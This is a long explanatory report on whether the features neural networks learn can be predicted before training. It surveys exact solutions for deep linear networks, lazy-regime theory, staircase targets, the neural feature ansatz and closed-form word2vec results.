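# Can the features a neural network learns be predicted before training?

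## What counts as predicting a learned feature

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that adjusts them until the program does its task well. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers who inspect trained networks still find order in them. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network called AlexNet detected edges and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns, though nobody had programmed either. Researchers call such internal detectors learned features. Whether anyone could have predicted them before training, from the network's design, data and training settings, depends a good deal on what one means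 by "feature" and "predict", since both words have several meanings.

### A network that reads digits

A standard teaching example has all the parts. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, describes a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values. These feed a row of 16 neurons, which feeds another row of 16, which feeds a final row of 10, one for each digit. The brightest of the ten is the network's answer. Each row is a layer, and the two in the middle are hidden layers. A neuron is just a place that holds a number, its activation. To compute it, the program multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function σ:

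a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The network has 42 biases and 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 connection weights, for a total of 13,002 adjustable numbers. Its representation of an image is the pattern of activations that the image produces.

Training starts from random weights, which give useless answers. A cost function, or loss, measures how wrong the answers are. For each training image, it sums the squared differences between the ten output activations and the ten desired ones (for a picture of a 3, a one in the place for 3 and zeros elsewhere), then averages these sums over tens of thousands of images. The gradient of the loss is a list of 13,002 slopes, one for each weight and bias, showing how steeply the loss rises as that weight or bias increases. Gradient descent moves every weight and bias a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes, and repeats.

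Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce any such system to four ingredients: the architecture (the layers, their sizes and how they connect), the data, the objective (here the loss) and the learning rule (the update step and settings such as its size). They count the starting weights as part of the learning rule, but it helps to treat the random seed as a fifth ingredient, because it fixes the random choices of a run, including the starting weights and the order of the images. On hardware that does its arithmetic identically every time, these five ingredients fully determine the trained network.

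The 3Blue1Brown lesson also describes a hope that one hidden layer of the digit network might detect edges and the next might combine them into loops and lines. None of the five ingredients mentions edges, so the hope is based on how a person might break up the task, which is weak evidence for what a network will learn. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that learned modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock. A person might use simple carries, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

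### What a feature is

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the feature. For example, if neuron 5 is active exactly when the image has a vertical edge on the left, it represents that edge. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers have shifted from studying single neurons towards studying directions in activation space.

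The 16 activations of a hidden layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 16-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a set of proportions, such as 0.6 of neuron 1 and 0.8 of neuron 2. If an image gives those neurons activations of 0.5 and 0.25, the feature along that direction has strength 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states the working assumption behind this picture, which is that a layer's activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its pattern is present in the input.

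Some features need more than one number. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions, as do the months of the year. The paper's experiments altered the internal activity of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. According to the summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, the experiments gave evidence that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic.

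This report refers repeatedly to two tools for finding features. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.

None of this is a formal definition. Simon and colleagues list formally defining learned features among ten open directions for the theory, and Sharkey and colleagues call satisfying definitions "elusive". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis, which might be the neuron, the direction or the component of a larger circuit. Barez and colleagues propose that a feature should be a geometric structure whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. A probe alone cannot establish this,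 because it only shows that the information is present. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) starts instead with functions that assign a value to each context, and singles out those whose values a linear operation can recover from the network.

Theorists of learning have a different notion again, which *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) sets beside the interpretability one. For them, feature learning occurs when a quantity called the neural tangent kernel changes during training. For two inputs x and x′ it is the dot product of two gradients taken with respect to the weights,

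K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

which is roughly how far a training step on one input shifts the output on the other. This is precise but hard to interpret. A theorem may establish that the kernel moves, and so that the network is outside the lazy regime (training in which internal representations barely change), without identifying a single edge detector.

Looser definitions have the opposite problem. In the comments under *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the post's writer says that one could rescue a hypothesis about features by making the definition vaguer, and calls this common. A prediction can be rescued the same way unless whoever makes it specifies in advance which measurement would count as finding the feature.

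### Five targets

Someone who predicts, before training, that the digit classifier will learn an edge detector is claiming only that the feature will exist. To make a claim about geometry, they would also have to say how a feature will be arranged in the space of activations, for example that the months will form a circle rather than twelve unrelated directions.

One could be sure that a feature will form without knowing when. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), whose position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* urges researchers to study training as a process, cite the discovery that induction heads form abruptly, early in the training of language models. An induction head is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copies what followed it.

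It is hard to predict which neurons in a hidden layer will carry a feature, because the neurons are interchangeable. Swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. Since the program draws the starting weights at random, every neuron in the layer has the same chance of developing the feature. If exactly one neuron in a layer of 16 will become an edge detector, a forecaster without the seed has only a one in sixteen chance of picking it, however good the theory. It is more reasonable to ask which layer will carry the feature, because layers are not interchangeable in this way.

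The last thing to predict is the behaviour that the feature drives. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction inside language models that researchers can use to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. They caution that other structures may also carry refusal, so someone who had predicted this direction would still not know when the model refuses. Someone could also predict a model's behaviour correctly without knowing anything about its features.

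### Grades of prediction

The strongest grade is derivation, which means calculating the outcome from the training set-up or from data statistics without training the network in question. Simon and colleagues give the example of a 2014 study of deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear function σ. In that study, Saxe and co-workers solved the equations of training exactly for convenient starting weights and inputs. In their solution, the network learns the patterns that link input to output one after another, strongest first.

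A fitted forecast uses a formula whose constants come from earlier training runs. Scaling laws are the familiar example. A language model's loss L falls as a power of the computation C used to train it, L = aC⁻ᵇ, so a developer can estimate a and b from small runs and then predict the loss of a large one. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the loss by about 11 per cent. This is useful, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet derive the exponents beforehand across realistic settings, and Biderman and colleagues point out that one can fit a curve to past runs without understanding what drives it. The loss is also an average over many examples, so predicting it is very different from predicting a feature.

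Some predictions extrapolate from early checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves partway through training. In 2023 Biderman and co-workers found that checkpoints predict what a language model will have memorised by the end of training better than smaller, fully trained models do. But by the time a checkpoint is saved, some of the training has already happened, and the feature being predicted may already have formed.

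A theory can also explain a feature after it has been observed. In 2020 Papyan and co-workers observed what they called neural collapse. Late in a classifier's training, the final hidden layer's representations of each class bunch tightly around a centre, and the centres spread out until all are equally far apart. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the loss under a common choice of loss function with a small penalty on large weights. The observation came first, so its agreement with the theory is weak evidence; someone who knows the answer can pick assumptions that yield it. Testing the theory on a new kind of classifier that meets its conditions would still be a real prediction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* cites 2024 work by Shai and co-workers, who predicted a fractal arrangement in a transformer's representations and then verified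 it.

### Why the equations of training are not a prediction

All of this may seem odd for a system in which, as Simon and colleagues write, "nothing about the learning process is hidden". With θ for the full list of weights, η for the step size and L for the loss, the whole of plain gradient descent is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

But each step needs the gradient at the weights the previous step produced, so calculating the final weights from this equation means computing every gradient in order, which is the same as training the network. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of this process, not to any part of it being hidden.

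There is almost certainly no general shortcut for predicting the outcome of every training run. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) proved that a suitably chosen list of training examples, repeated in the same order, can make the weights of a very simple learner carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for not yet computed, and small groups of examples act as logic gates. Deciding whether the first weight will ever become positive is therefore PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as deciding who has a winning strategy in a generalised form of chess. The construction extends to networks with one hidden layer. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) showed that gradient descent on one example at a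 time can emulate any efficient learning algorithm if the starting network is built for the purpose, so a method that could predict every training run would also have to predict the results of every efficient learning algorithm.

These are worst cases, with data or starting weights that no practitioner would use. In the simplest construction by Chatziafratis and colleagues, the weights as a whole settle close to a single point, and the complex computation happens in small movements around it. So one can easily predict roughly where the weights end up, even though predicting those small movements is intractable.

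Ordinary networks are also sensitive to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training, but not later, reliably led the copies to different solutions, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight path between them. Using wider or shallower networks, or increasing the step size more slowly, reduced the instability near the start but did not eliminate it. Predicting the exact weights therefore requires the exact seed, and even then amounts to repeating the run. Different weights can still encode the same features, so the experiment is stronger evidence against predicting weights than against predicting features.

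Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* connects machine learning to computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them. Deep linear networks show that this does not hold everywhere. If it held at every level of detail, nothing about the learned features could be predicted before training.

A prediction is worth having if it beats training the network and looking. It can be faster, as when a calculation from word counts takes minutes and the training run takes months. It can also be more general, because a single run yields facts about a single network, while a good theory would cover every seed or every width. A more general prediction gives up detail. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the seed-specific part as noise, and Simon and colleagues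 compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world. An ordinary laptop can train the digit classifier in minutes, so a prediction would save little time there and would have to apply to digit classifiers in general to be worth having. For a language model that its developer can afford to train only once, even a rough forecast about that one model would be valuable.

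## Features derived mathematically in simplified networks

A deep linear network omits the nonlinear function σ, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Two such layers can compute only what a single matrix can, which makes these networks useless for most practical purposes. Their training is still interesting because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training dynamics exactly, and its solution is still the clearest example of learned features that one can calculate without training the network.

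### What a linear network will learn

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the solution to a hierarchy of living things. A small version of that example shows the method. The network receives one of four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and must output its properties. All four can grow, the animals can move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network has one input neuron per item, one output neuron per property, and a hidden layer in between.

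The exact solution requires whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong. Giving each item its own input neuron meets this requirement. The data then affect training only through the input-output correlation matrix Σ. Each entry of Σ is the product of one input and one output, summed over the training examples. In this example, Σ is the table of which item has which property.

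The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, or modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The modes are the features the network will learn. Each mode pairs a pattern over items, v, with a pattern over properties, u, and its singular value s measures the strength of the pairing. For the four living things, the strongest mode (s = √7, about 2.65) weights all the items equally and describes an average living thing. The next (s = √3, about 1.73) is positive for the canary and the salmon and negative for the oak and the rose, which corresponds to moving versus having roots. Two weaker modes, both with s = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

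To find out when it will learn them, one needs the equations of training. For gradient descent in very small steps, with W₁ and W₂ for the two layers and τ for the inverse of the step size, they are

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)
τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

The bracket is the error that remains. In general the modes compete for the hidden neurons, and the equations are hard to solve. Saxe and colleagues got round this by choosing small starting weights that are already aligned with the modes, so that each mode passes through the hidden layer along its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The modes then never interact. If a mode has weight p in the first layer and q in the second, then τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq). When p and q start equal they stay equal, and the mode's strength a = pq follows

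τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

and the mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀). Suppose that a₀ = 0.01. A mode with s = 4 reaches half strength at about 0.75τ and a mode with s = 1 at about 2.30τ. At 0.75τ, when the strong mode is halfway there, the weak one has only reached 0.04. A network with no hidden layer behaves quite differently, since all its modes reach half strength at around 0.7τ, whatever their s. So the hidden layer is what makes the network learn its features one at a time.

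In the living-things example, the network will therefore learn to tell animals from plants before it can tell a canary from a salmon. Along the way, it will temporarily raise its output for "can fly" when the input is the salmon. For that output, the average-living-thing mode contributes 0.25, the animal-plant mode another 0.25, and the canary-salmon mode −0.5. The network learns the canary-salmon mode last, so the output climbs towards 0.5 before it falls back to the correct value of 0. Saxe and colleagues found this rise and fall in their own version of the example, and proved that it never happens in a network without a hidden layer.

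The solution also gives the geometry of the hidden layer. Item i has coordinate √a · vᵢ along each mode's direction, so the data determine the distances between items. Rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so the directions could be any rotated set. One can therefore predict that the representations of animals and plants will separate, and when, but not which neurons will encode the difference.

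Some features never form, and in two cases the mathematics gives the condition. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are modes, the network keeps only the strongest. With two hidden neurons, the network above would learn the average living thing and the animal-plant distinction and would never separate the canary from the salmon. The other case is a category buried in noise. Saxe and colleagues considered Nₒ items and N_f properties, with a category of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f properties. Members have these properties with probability p, and any other pairing of item and property occurs with probability q. The network picks up the category only if

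C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f/√(NₒN_f)

is greater than 1. Suppose that there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and that the first factor equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has C = 1.26, so the network learns it, at least roughly. One of 30 items and 30 properties has C = 0.71, and the network misses it entirely. Simulations with many different settings all fell on the curve that the theory gives for how well the network recovers a category.

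Earlier simulations of nonlinear networks had already shown broad distinctions forming before fine ones, so the mathematics explains that pattern after the fact. The timings are a better test of prediction. Saxe and colleagues simulated a network learning 32 items with 1,000 properties, generated from a five-level family tree. Its learning curves were close to those given by the formula, even though it started from small random weights instead of the aligned ones that the derivation assumes. The curves were also close for a network with a nonlinear function in its hidden layer, although the paper warns that this probably depends on the problem.

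### Predictable performance without learned features

There is another way to make training solvable, which is to make the network linear in its weights and leave it nonlinear in its inputs. When the weights barely move, the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This is the lazy regime. The gradients at the start act as a fixed list of features, and training only decides how much weight each one gets, as in ordinary linear regression. The neural tangent kernel K, which measures how far a training step on one input shifts the output on another, keeps its starting value throughout. If the network's outputs start at zero and the loss is the squared error, the trained network's answer to a new input x is

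f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. In an infinitely wide network, K depends on the architecture and on the typical size of the starting weights, but not on the random seed. So anyone with the architecture and the data can calculate the answers of the trained network, and Simon and colleagues describe theories of this kind that accurately predict its error on new data as well.

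This works only because the network learns no features. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) point out that in a closely related infinite-width limit, the representations inside the network do not depend on the training targets. If one such network is trained to sort photographs by animal and another to sort the same photographs by weather, their hidden layers will have the same geometry. Engineers can use thermodynamics to simulate an engine before they build it, but Helias and colleagues note that there is no comparably comprehensive theory for assessing a network architecture before training it.

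Whether a network will be lazy is easy to predict. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and co-workers in which a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. The neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and the experimenters multiply the student's output by a constant α. With α = 30, the student's weights hardly move even though the loss falls, because the multiplication makes tiny changes in the weights enough to fit the data. With α = 0.1, the weights must change more, and they grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's neurons. Scaling the final layer's weights has a similar effect in very wide networks. Shrinking them in proportion to 1/width gives feature learning, while 1/√width gives the lazy regime.

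This prediction can be made from one setting before training starts, but it covers only whether features will form, not what they will be. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) happens close to the lazy regime. If so, lazy theories may be more useful for predicting the effects of fine-tuning than for predicting which features a model first learns.

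For linear networks in the feature-learning regime, one can write down the first change in the representation exactly. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, studied infinitely wide linear networks with any number of layers after a single step of gradient descent. They described each layer by a table of similarities, which lists the dot product of the representations of every pair of training inputs. Before training, this table equals G, the table for the raw inputs. After one step of size η on n examples with targets y, the table for layer ℓ is

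G + (η²d/n²) G y yᵀ G, where d = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

So each layer gains one new direction, which points towards the target. The effect is 14 times as strong in the third layer as in the first. Bhandarkar and Hanin also found that if the inputs vary equally in every direction, regression on the new features never beats well-tuned regression on the raw inputs. It can when the inputs vary strongly along one direction and the target depends on that direction.

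### Beyond linear networks

Real networks are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. Theorists have solved special cases but have no general solution for these networks, and Simon and colleagues put finding one first in their list of open directions.

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear theory to ReLU networks. For any given input, a ReLU neuron is either off or on, and it is linear when on. If we know which neurons are on for which inputs, we can therefore divide the network into linear pathways and apply the equations of Saxe and colleagues to each. Jarvis and colleagues tested this on a task with two possible solutions. A network can check whether the first two inputs have the same sign, which requires a nonlinear rule, or it can use a third input, which is +Δ for one answer and −Δ for the other. They calculated how quickly a network would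 learn each solution and found that real ReLU networks matched the faster one. By their calculation, the nonlinear rule is learned faster when Δ is below √(2/3), about 0.82, so networks use it there even though the third input alone would be enough.

This impressive forecast depended on someone first thinking of the two candidate patterns of on and off neurons. In a harder task, the network had to give different answers about the same objects in three contexts. The pathways that reproduced the ReLU network's learning were each active in two of the three contexts and corrected one another's errors, whereas the obvious guess is one pathway per context. The paper also describes a way to find the patterns by clustering the activity of a ReLU network, but this requires training the network first.

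Other theorists ask which functions a network can learn when the target depends on only a few of its inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, took inputs made of d random values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compared targets such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

The product x₁x₂x₃ and the longer target, which adds the terms x₁ and x₁x₂, depend on the same three inputs, and the network has to learn which three. With the product alone, the early gradients contain almost no information about which inputs matter. The average of x₁ · x₁x₂x₃ is the average of x₂x₃, which is zero, so x₁ is no more correlated with the answer than an irrelevant input is. The same is true of x₂ and x₃, and of any two of the three together. With the longer target, x₁ correlates with the answer from the start, so the hidden neurons become sensitive to it.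 The term x₁x₂ then makes them sensitive to x₂, and after that x₁x₂x₃ makes them sensitive to x₃.

According to the theorem, wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in the feature-learning regime on a number of examples proportional to d, can learn the target only if its terms can be ordered so that each brings in at most one new input. This condition is also sufficient, except for special choices of coefficients. A network can still learn x₁x₂x₃ alone, but it needs more examples. Lazy networks do not benefit from the staircase, because they cannot use what they have learned about x₁ to find x₂.

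This result predicts which features will form easily, and in what order, from only the target and the distribution of the inputs. Changing the distribution can change the prediction. If each input were +1 three-quarters of the time, x₁ would have a covariance of 0.19 with x₁x₂x₃ and an irrelevant input would still have none, so the two would be distinguishable from the start of training. However, nobody can write down the target for a task like recognising dogs, so nobody can check whether it is a staircase.

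### When a concept becomes a direction

Researchers who study language models often assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space, whatever the context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived when this should be true. They considered squares and circles that were either red or blue. Subtracting the average representation of a red circle from that of a red square gives one "shape" direction, and doing the same with blue objects gives another. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

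Both the inputs and the targets have a certain amount of this alignment before training. Let ν be the strength of the pattern that depends on shape and colour jointly, divided by the strength of the pattern that depends on shape alone. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the alignment ends at

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ is the ratio for the inputs and ν_y the ratio for the targets. If either is zero, shape ends up with exactly one direction. Extra layers bring the result closer to the targets. With an alignment of 0.2 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, the last hidden layer ends at 0.57 in a network with one hidden layer and at 0.75 in a network with six.

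The size of the starting weights does not affect this final alignment, but it does affect how the alignment changes during training. From very small weights, the alignment rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. Someone who stopped training during that period would conclude that the network had a perfect shape direction. So even with an exact theory, predicting the learned features requires knowing how long the developer will train.

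To get these solutions, Yang and colleagues assumed a good deal of symmetry in the data and an output layer that is always optimal. They then trained small image networks that break these assumptions. As predicted, smaller starting weights led to a higher peak, and final alignment rose with depth, though the results matched the predictions in direction and not in exact numbers.

They also proved that two common nonlinear functions can only weaken positive alignment, at least in very wide networks with one hidden layer. From this they predicted that, in models other people had already trained, switching off the nonlinear function in the block just before the measured activity should make concept directions more consistent. It did so in the language model Gemma 4 E2B for all 18 concepts they tried, each a pair of languages such as English and Spanish. Probes trained on these concepts also transferred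 better, by about one percentage point on average. It is surprising that a theory that starts from two shapes and two colours applies to a language model, although it predicts only how an existing feature will respond to a change, not which features the model has.

### A regularity that needs the trained network

Some researchers have worked from the other end, by looking for a rule that trained networks obey. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution). For the first layer it reads

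W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over the data of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

The left side is a table with a row and a column for each input, and its diagonal shows how much weight the first layer gives to each one. The gradient on the right measures how much the trained network's output changes when an input changes. So the first layer gives the most weight to the inputs that most affect the output. Similar formulas hold for deeper layers.

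The correlation between the two sides was above 0.97 for the first layer on four tasks with photographs of faces, and its median across 121 tasks with tabular data was above 0.85. The rule can also reveal unexpected features. For example, a network that detected lipstick with 91 per cent accuracy relied on the eyes. Replacing the eyes in the test photographs lowered its accuracy by 27 percentage points, while replacing the lips lowered it by less than 4.

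But the ansatz can't predict features before training, because f is the trained function. At initialization, f is random, and its gradients contain no information about lipstick. The ansatz is also only approximate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved it in restricted settings, such as training on a single example from zero weights, and Simon and colleagues describe it as an empirical law that has been only partly explained.

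A recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, avoids this circularity by learning features without a neural network or backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer. It predicts the answer for a new example from the closest training examples, and measures closeness with a matrix M that sets how much each input variable counts. At first all variables count equally. The machine fits the data, computes the average outer product of the fitted function's gradients, uses the result as the new M, and fits again. After a few rounds, M gives more weight to the variables that matter for the prediction. On 12 face-classification tasks, the leading direction of M had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the leading direction in the first layer of a trained network.

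This is more than a regularity, because the calculation matches the network's features using only the data.

By that standard it is a derivation, and it covers real photographs. However, it applies only to the first layer of fully connected networks, and the match can fail. Pasternak (2025) found in *K-Inverse-RFM* that recursive feature machines perform much worse than neural networks on arithmetic tasks when some training labels are wrong or some kinds of example are rare.

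Boix-Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *FACT: the Features at Convergence Theorem for neural networks*, replaced the guess with an equation that they could prove. It applies when training includes weight decay, a penalty of strength λ that pulls all weights towards zero. Once training has converged, the pull of the penalty on each layer must exactly balance the pull of the loss. Multiplying this balance by Wᵀ gives

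WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ₕℓ) hᵀ,

where h is the input to the layer and ∇ₕℓ is the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to h. The equation is exact at convergence, which the ansatz is not, but its right side also comes from the trained network. It can rule out a proposed set of features as inconsistent, and it can drive a modified recursive feature machine. It cannot tell anyone in advance which of the many consistent solutions training will reach.

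### Does the worst case rule out a general theory?

One could accept all these results and still doubt that they will ever lead to a general method for predicting features. Abbe and Sandon's proof that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm seems to support that doubt.

But that proof needs a specially built starting network, so it does not cover the runs that people want to predict. The imitation also depends on the details of training. In the same paper, Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent on the full dataset, with a little noise in each step, cannot efficiently learn the product of an unknown set of inputs when the set may be of any size. Other efficient algorithms learn such products easily, so theorists can predict that this version of gradient descent will fail to imitate them.

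The worst case shows that any theorem about learned features must assume something about the data or the starting weights. The results above variously assume whitened inputs, a staircase target and two symmetrical concepts. Simon and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Since deep learning works on images, sound and text, these must have something in common that it exploits. Candidates include power laws (for example, a few words are very common and most are rare) and hierarchical structure, in which small parts make up larger ones.

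None of this shows that features are easy to predict from natural data. The statistics that matter for a large language model may be so numerous that collecting them would take as much work as training. The worst-case proofs leave that question open, and only attempts to predict features from natural data can settle it.

### What a theory would leave out

Simon and colleagues expect a theory to emerge that they call learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. It would predict averages over many weights and examples, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. They also expect it to fail for small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of realistic ones.

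They leave the meaning of features to mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart to see how they work, because meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. Similarly, in the living-things example, the calculation yields a pattern that is positive for two items and negative for the other two, but a person who knows what the items are has to label it "animal or plant". This is easy with four items, but labelling thousands of modes in a large model could take more work than calculating them.

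The paper also answers sceptics who point out that decades of effort have produced no theory. It replies that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and precise, and that most sciences took decades to mature. These points are fair, but they show only that the lack of a theory so far is weak evidence that none is possible. The paper answers those who think language models are too complicated by arguing that partial theories are already useful. For example, developers can tune the step size on a small model and use it on a large one, thanks to the same analysis of width that separates lazy networks from feature-learning ones. However, this example involves predicting good settings rather than features.

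Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people working with AI to make the breakthroughs, and argue that human oversight will need a theory humans can follow. The answer to the narrower question of whether features are predictable doesn't depend on who finds the theory.

The last objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both, and the derivations support this. In the linear network, the features can be derived from the correlation matrix in a few lines of algebra. For natural images and text, the hard part is knowing which statistics to use instead of that matrix.

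## Features calculated from statistics of text and images

For text, one candidate for that matrix is a table of co-occurrence statistics, or how often pairs of words appear near each other. Anyone with the text can compile it before training starts. Some theorists have used such tables to explain regular shapes that other researchers had already found inside language models.

### Circles, curves and maps

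*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found the circles of weekdays and months by searching through trained models. It grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by similarity and plotted the model's activity within each group. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, an early language model, one had the days of the week in order around a circle, another had the months, and another had the years of the twentieth century. Later work describes historical years as an open curve with ripples, which are extra bends that appear when more dimensions are examined.

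In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for features representing places and dates. They ran thousands of names through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. A weighted sum of these activations was enough to recover roughly where a place is or when a song or film came out. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used data from the same source to fit curved features for time and place in the smallest of these models.

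Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2 all develop a circle of months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B seem to use their circles to answer questions such as "what is five months after November?", but GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 similar questions about weekdays correctly, where guessing among the seven days would get 7. Since the circle can form in a model that can't do the arithmetic, something other than a need for arithmetic must explain why it forms.

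### From word counts to word vectors

The simplest models with these shapes are word-embedding models, which give each word one vector (a list of numbers) regardless of context. The best known is word2vec, from 2013. Training raises the dot product of two words' vectors when the words appear near each other and lowers it when they are paired at random.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what a close approximation of word2vec learns. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The model learns from the matrix

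Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

which compares how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance. An entry is 0 if they meet exactly as often as chance would have it, 1 if they meet three times as often, and −2 if they never meet.

To arrive at M, the derivation changes word2vec in two ways. It replaces the loss with a polynomial that is nearly the same when the vectors are small, and it weights the word pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

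‖WWᵀ − M‖²,

where each row of W is the vector of one word. Training therefore tries to make the dot product of every two word vectors equal to the corresponding entry of M. With only d numbers per word it can't do so exactly, and the best it can do is to keep the d strongest eigenmodes of M. An eigenmode is a pattern of values over the words, φ, that M merely rescales, so that Mφ = λφ. The eigenvalue λ measures its strength, and word i gets the coordinate √λ · φ(i) along it.

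Like a deep linear network, the model learns these modes one at a time, strongest first. The result here does not require whitened inputs or any other special property of the data. It also holds for very small random starting weights, although part of the argument for this has not yet been rigorously proved.

Karkada and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers in each word's vector. On a standard set of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), accuracy was 68.0 per cent for word2vec and 66.3 per cent for vectors calculated directly from M, without gradient descent. The calculation took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

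The choice of matrix matters greatly. Theorists had known since 2014 that word2vec would reproduce the matrix log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) with unlimited dimensions. But the best 200-dimensional approximation to that matrix scores only 8.4 per cent, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that almost never appear together, and the approximation uses up its capacity on these pairs, which hardly matter.

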